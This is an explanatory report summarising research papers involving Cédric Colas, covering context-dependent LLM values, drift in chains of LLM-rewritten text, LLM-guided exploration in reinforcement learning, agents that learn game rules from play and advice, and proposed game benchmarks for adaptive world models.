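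Changing the conversation topic or the text format significantly shifted all 16 values, and changing the type of music shifted 13. The team compared the sizes of these shifts with changes in people using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. The largest shift in the model was 5.86, for power, between chat and C++ code. The largest shift in the human studies was 0.53. One study found a shift of this size over eight years of early adulthood, and another found it after people read a text meant to make them value kindness more.

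This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. In the human studies, the spread is between people, while for the model it is between repeats with reordered answers. If those repeats vary less than people do, d will be larger for the same shift. A fairer test is whether the order of priorities stays the same, measured by a correlation that is 1 when the pattern is unchanged and near 0 when the two patterns are unrelated. The lowest average correlation in the human studies was 0.59, again over several years of early adulthood. For the model, it averaged only 0.05 between chat and C++, so the format of the questions could rearrange its priorities almost completely. The music paragraphs mostly left them in place, as the correlation never fell below 0.77, which is within the human range.

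Kovač and colleagues described an LLM as a "superposition of perspectives", with the context determining which one appears. They concluded that it is misleading to treat an LLM as an individual with its own values. They then tested how well 16 models could adopt a perspective on request. Each model's score was its average on the requested values minus its average on the others, with each value rated from 0 to 1. In the full tests, the best score was 0.68 for personal values and about 0.27 for cultural values. Several models scored close to zero. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so current ones may score differently.

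### What happens when models pass text along

LLMs also increasingly work from text that other LLMs have written. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) studied how such text changes. They used a method from research on human culture: each participant passes a story to the next. Colas was fourth of eight authors on the paper, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025.

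The researchers started with 20 texts written by people and had a model rephrase each one, take inspiration from it or continue it. A fresh copy of the model then did the same to the result, and so on for 50 steps. With six models and five repeats, this made 1,800 chains. At every step, software measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the text was.

The team wanted to know whether different starting texts drifted towards the same place, which they called an attractor. For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts its value at the end of a chain from its value at the start:

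end = I + s × start

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to a fixed point at I/(1 − s). The attractor's strength is 1 minus the absolute value of s. Suppose that for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1, I is 0.4 and s is 0.2. The fixed point is then 0.5. A gloomy text at −0.8 would reach 0.24 after one chain and about 0.45 after a second. A cheerful text at 1 would fall to 0.6 after one chain. The strength here is 0.8, so the starting text soon makes little difference.

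Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense, though some were weak. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. It was also stronger for toxicity than for the other properties, with toxicity quickly falling to almost zero. GPT-3.5 made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o mini made them longer. The main results also held with 100 starting texts and with differently worded instructions.

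A single fixed point is sometimes too simple a description. With two of the Llama models, positivity split into two clusters, which one straight line can't capture. The main chains also each used one model and one instruction and involved no people, so they are only a rough guide to how text changes online.

When asked to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than Llama3-8B at the first step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic. Perez and colleagues point out that a developer who tested only single responses could therefore choose the wrong model for a system in which models build on each other's output.

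## What came out of the collaborations at MIT?

Colas's main result at MIT is a model of how people combine advice with their own experience when they learn something new. Before that, he wrote two papers with Andreas, one in which an LLM suggests goals to an agent and another in which an agent describes in words what it has learned.

### ELLM: goals suggested by a language model

An agent that seeks novelty can spend a long time on things no person would bother with, such as trying every arrangement of the furniture in a house. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) used a method called ELLM to try to steer exploration towards useful behaviour. Colas was the fourth of eight authors.

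As the agent plays, an LLM reads a description of its surroundings and suggests goals, such as chopping a nearby tree. After each action, a captioning program describes what the agent did. A second language model turns the caption and the suggestions into lists of numbers, which the system compares to measure how close they are in meaning. If the best match passes a threshold, the agent gets a reward equal to the similarity. It can get a reward for each goal only once per episode, so it has to pursue other goals to get more.

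The team mainly tested ELLM agents in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft with a tree of achievements, to which they added many useless actions, such as "eat zombie". The agents never saw the list of achievements but learned to unlock about six per episode. Agents rewarded for novelty unlocked fewer than three, while an agent rewarded for exactly the right goals unlocked nine.

Du and colleagues also warn that an agent trained this way may never learn a key skill if the LLM doesn't suggest it. In Crafter, for example, the LLM never suggested making a wooden pickaxe. Most of their tests relied on perfect captions from the simulator, which a real robot wouldn't have. Performance dropped when they used a captioner trained on human descriptions, though it remained fairly good.

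### Putting a strategy into words

*Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (Srivastava, Colas and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that produce language as well as use it. The agent first tries a task. An LLM then compares the agent's best and worst attempts and writes a rule that explains the difference, such as "go south on red". The agent trains further with this rule as a guide, and the cycle repeats. The method is modelled on the inner speech that Vygotsky described in children.

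For RL agents, the rule works as a bonus. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the future reward it will get if it takes action a in situation s. The LLM reads the rule and gives each action a probability, π(a | s). During training, the agent favours the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + λ log π(a | s)

where λ sets how much the rule counts. With "go south on red", the LLM should favour south in red cells and give every move the same probability elsewhere. In those other cells the bonus is equal for all moves, so the agent relies on its own experience.

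One of the five tests used mazes in which coloured cells hinted at the best move. In the first maze, agents with rules learned no faster than ordinary RL agents. But in a new maze with the same colour code, the agents with rules learned faster than all the comparison agents. An LLM that followed the rules without RL never solved a maze in the time allowed.

The rules also helped people. When the team asked 50 university students to solve a new maze, those who had read one of the rules needed fewer steps than those who had seen a picture of the best route through a similar maze or had no help. In another test, a robot arm learned to lift a heavy paper bag by gripping it in less obvious places than the handles, such as the bottom.

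It is less clear that the benefit comes from language itself, because any summary of what separates good attempts from bad ones might help an agent just as much. Srivastava and colleagues did not test a summary without words. They argue that an agent would need to train on many versions of a task before such a summary became meaningful, whereas an LLM already has useful concepts. Rules based on mislabelled attempts slowed learning in the maze, which shows that the content of the rules matters. They also warn that people can trust a wrong rule because it is readable, which could be dangerous where safety is at stake.

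### Language and Experience: a model that learns from play and advice

In *Language and Experience*, which appeared at ICLR in 2026, Colas and colleagues studied learners who both receive advice and pass it on. Colas led the development of the model, ran the simulations and wrote the first draft. Tracey Mills and Ben Prystawski led the experiments with people.

The setting is ten simple video games from earlier research on human learning. The player moves a dark blue square around a grid of coloured squares and has to work out what the other colours do and how to win. Touching yellow might be fatal in one game and the way to win in another.

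The model represents each guess about the rules as a short program. The program specifies how each colour moves, what happens when two colours touch, and what wins or loses the game. Because the program runs, the agent can use it as a world model and simulate what would happen if it moved left or fired a shot. To decide which programs to believe, it uses Bayes' rule:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

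- T is a theory, meaning one complete guess about the rules.
- E is the agent's experience, meaning everything it has seen happen in the game.
- L is the language it has received, meaning the advice from an earlier player.
- P(T) is how plausible the theory is before any evidence. Theories with fewer rules start out more plausible.
- P(E | T) is how probable the experience would be if the theory were true. The agent replays its own actions 20 times under the theory and counts how often the same events occur.
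- P(L | T) is how probable it is that someone who believed the theory would write this advice. An LLM receives a description of the theory with instructions to write advice for the next player, and the model reads off the probability of the exact message.
- P(T | E, L) is how much the agent should believe the theory after all the evidence. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the agent rescales the results to add up to 1.

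Suppose the message is "avoid yellow at all cost!" and the agent is considering only two theories. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

| | Yellow kills the player | Yellow is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility at the start, P(T) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Probability of the advice, P(L \| T) | 0.001 | 0.00002 |
| Probability of the experience before touching yellow, P(E \| T) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
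| **Belief before touching yellow** | **93%** | **7%** |
| Probability of the experience after touching yellow and surviving, P(E \| T) | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| **Belief after touching yellow and surviving** | **11%** | **89%** |

The exact message is improbable under either theory, but it is 50 times more probable if the writer thinks yellow is deadly. Only this ratio affects the result, so the LLM doesn't have to predict people's wording accurately. The advice raises the agent's belief that yellow kills from 20% to 93% before the agent goes near a yellow square. If the advice is wrong, one harmless touch is enough to reverse the conclusion, but an agent that trusts the warning may never touch yellow.

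Real games have too many possible theories to check them all, more than 10²⁰ with just five kinds of object, so the agent keeps 20 at once. It drops unlikely theories, copies likely ones and tries changing one rule at a time. The LLM speeds up this search by suggesting rules that fit the advice.

The agent also chooses its own subgoals, each a collision between two objects. A subgoal scores higher if it would help win the game or if the 20 theories predict different outcomes. If 12 theories predict that touching orange is fatal and eight predict that nothing will happen, the curiosity part of the score is 1 − 12/20 = 0.4. Helping to win the game adds 10, so curiosity matters mainly when the agent can't yet see how to make progress. After playing, the agent gives its best theory to the same LLM, which turns it into advice for the next player.

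### What advice did for people and for the model

The main analysis covers 120 participants, each of whom played five of the games. A third of them had no help, a third read advice from an earlier human player, and a third read advice from the model. Participants had 15 lives to complete four levels of each game. The researchers ran the model 20 times in each condition, which matched the number of people per game.

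Without advice, the median participant solved nine of the ten games within ten lives, and the model solved all ten. Advice from people cut the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25 for human players and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the model. The table shows the gains on a score from 0 to 1, which is higher when a player completes more levels or completes them sooner.

| Learner | Gain from human advice | Gain from model advice |
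|---|---|---|
| People | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Model | 0.04 | 0.09 |

All four gains were statistically significant. People's gains did not differ significantly between human and model advice, so the model's advice was about as good as another person's. The model learned clearly more from other copies of itself than from people. People's messages included analogies ("orange is like terminator") and general tips, such as taking time to look for safe patterns, which the model couldn't use. The model also had an advantage with its own messages, because it interpreted advice with the same LLM and prompt that had produced them.

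Advice helped most when it described a danger or a hidden mechanism. In four of the games, players who had read a warning died 37% to 67% less often. Advice helped least in games that depend on fast reactions, which players have to practise.

About 11% of the human messages contained mistakes. In one game, a message wrongly warned that the green blocks were dangerous. The person and the model that received it both avoided green completely for the first three episodes, while other players touched it five times on average. This is a single case, but it matches the weakness in the yellow example. Colas and colleagues compare it to findings that teaching can make children explore less, and say the model needs a way to judge how reliable advice is.

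The team also tested whether knowledge could build up over time, using chains of ten agents in which each agent had only two lives and then wrote a message for the next. Scores rose across generations in eight games, and the first generation had already mastered the other two. In two of the eight, later generations sometimes did worse than earlier ones. One of these games has two good strategies, but a message could describe only one, which may have kept later players from trying the other. The chains contained only models, so they show that the model can accumulate knowledge, but not that it does so the way people do.

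Two other kinds of agent did much worse. A standard deep RL agent completed no levels in ten lives. An agent built on the LLM LLaMA-3.1-70B, which could reason step by step and keep notes, never completed more than one level of a game, and in seven games it often completed none. The main model used the same LLM, so this is evidence that the structured theories added something to it. It is only weak evidence of how the much stronger LLMs of late 2026 would do.

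The comparison with people also needs care because the model searched for theories in the same programming language that defines the games, so the true rules were always among its options. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that this language is a rough approximation of how people think about games. The model also received the position and colour of every object directly. Extending the method to real, continuous environments would require better program synthesis and faster inference. Even for these small games, each run took between an hour and a day on a powerful graphics processor.

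### A proposal for testing how machines learn new worlds

The ten games were new to the participants, but any published game can end up in an AI system's training data. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a benchmark that would keep producing new games. Colas was the fourth of its 14 authors, who also included Tenenbaum, Andreas and François Chollet of the ARC Prize Foundation.

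They want to measure how quickly an agent works out the rules of an unfamiliar environment by acting in it, and how well it revises its ideas when the rules change. Many tests measure what a system has already learned from a large dataset, such as whether it can predict the next frame of a video. Others score an agent after millions of practice steps in one game. A system could do well on both kinds of test and still be slow to learn anything new. People are faster partly because they reuse general knowledge. Someone who moves to a new city needs a new mental map, but their understanding of physics still applies.

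In the proposed games, some rules would be hidden or change during play. The games would have to be easy for ordinary people to learn, so that researchers could compare machines with human players. The games would also need to range from physical puzzles to contests where a player has to guess what others want. Since a game stops being new once systems have practised it, Ying and colleagues suggest using LLMs to alter or combine existing games and having people check the results.

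Researchers would evaluate a system on its final score, how many attempts it needed to reach average human performance, how it explored, and what it had worked out about the rules. What it had worked out is easier to examine when its theories are programs, as in *Language and Experience*, than when it is a neural network, although researchers can ask an LLM questions about the game.

Ying and colleagues leave open whether fast learning requires a world model, because a very large system might adapt just by recognising patterns from its training. They also don't know how well results from games would carry over to the real world.

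Several of the same researchers, though not Colas, have since built a related benchmark. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted 100 popular games and compared how seven AI models and 106 people scored in two minutes of play. The best model reached 8.5% of the median human score. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer systems have since overtaken. All seven models received a description of each game, so the benchmark only partly tests whether a system can discover rules for itself.
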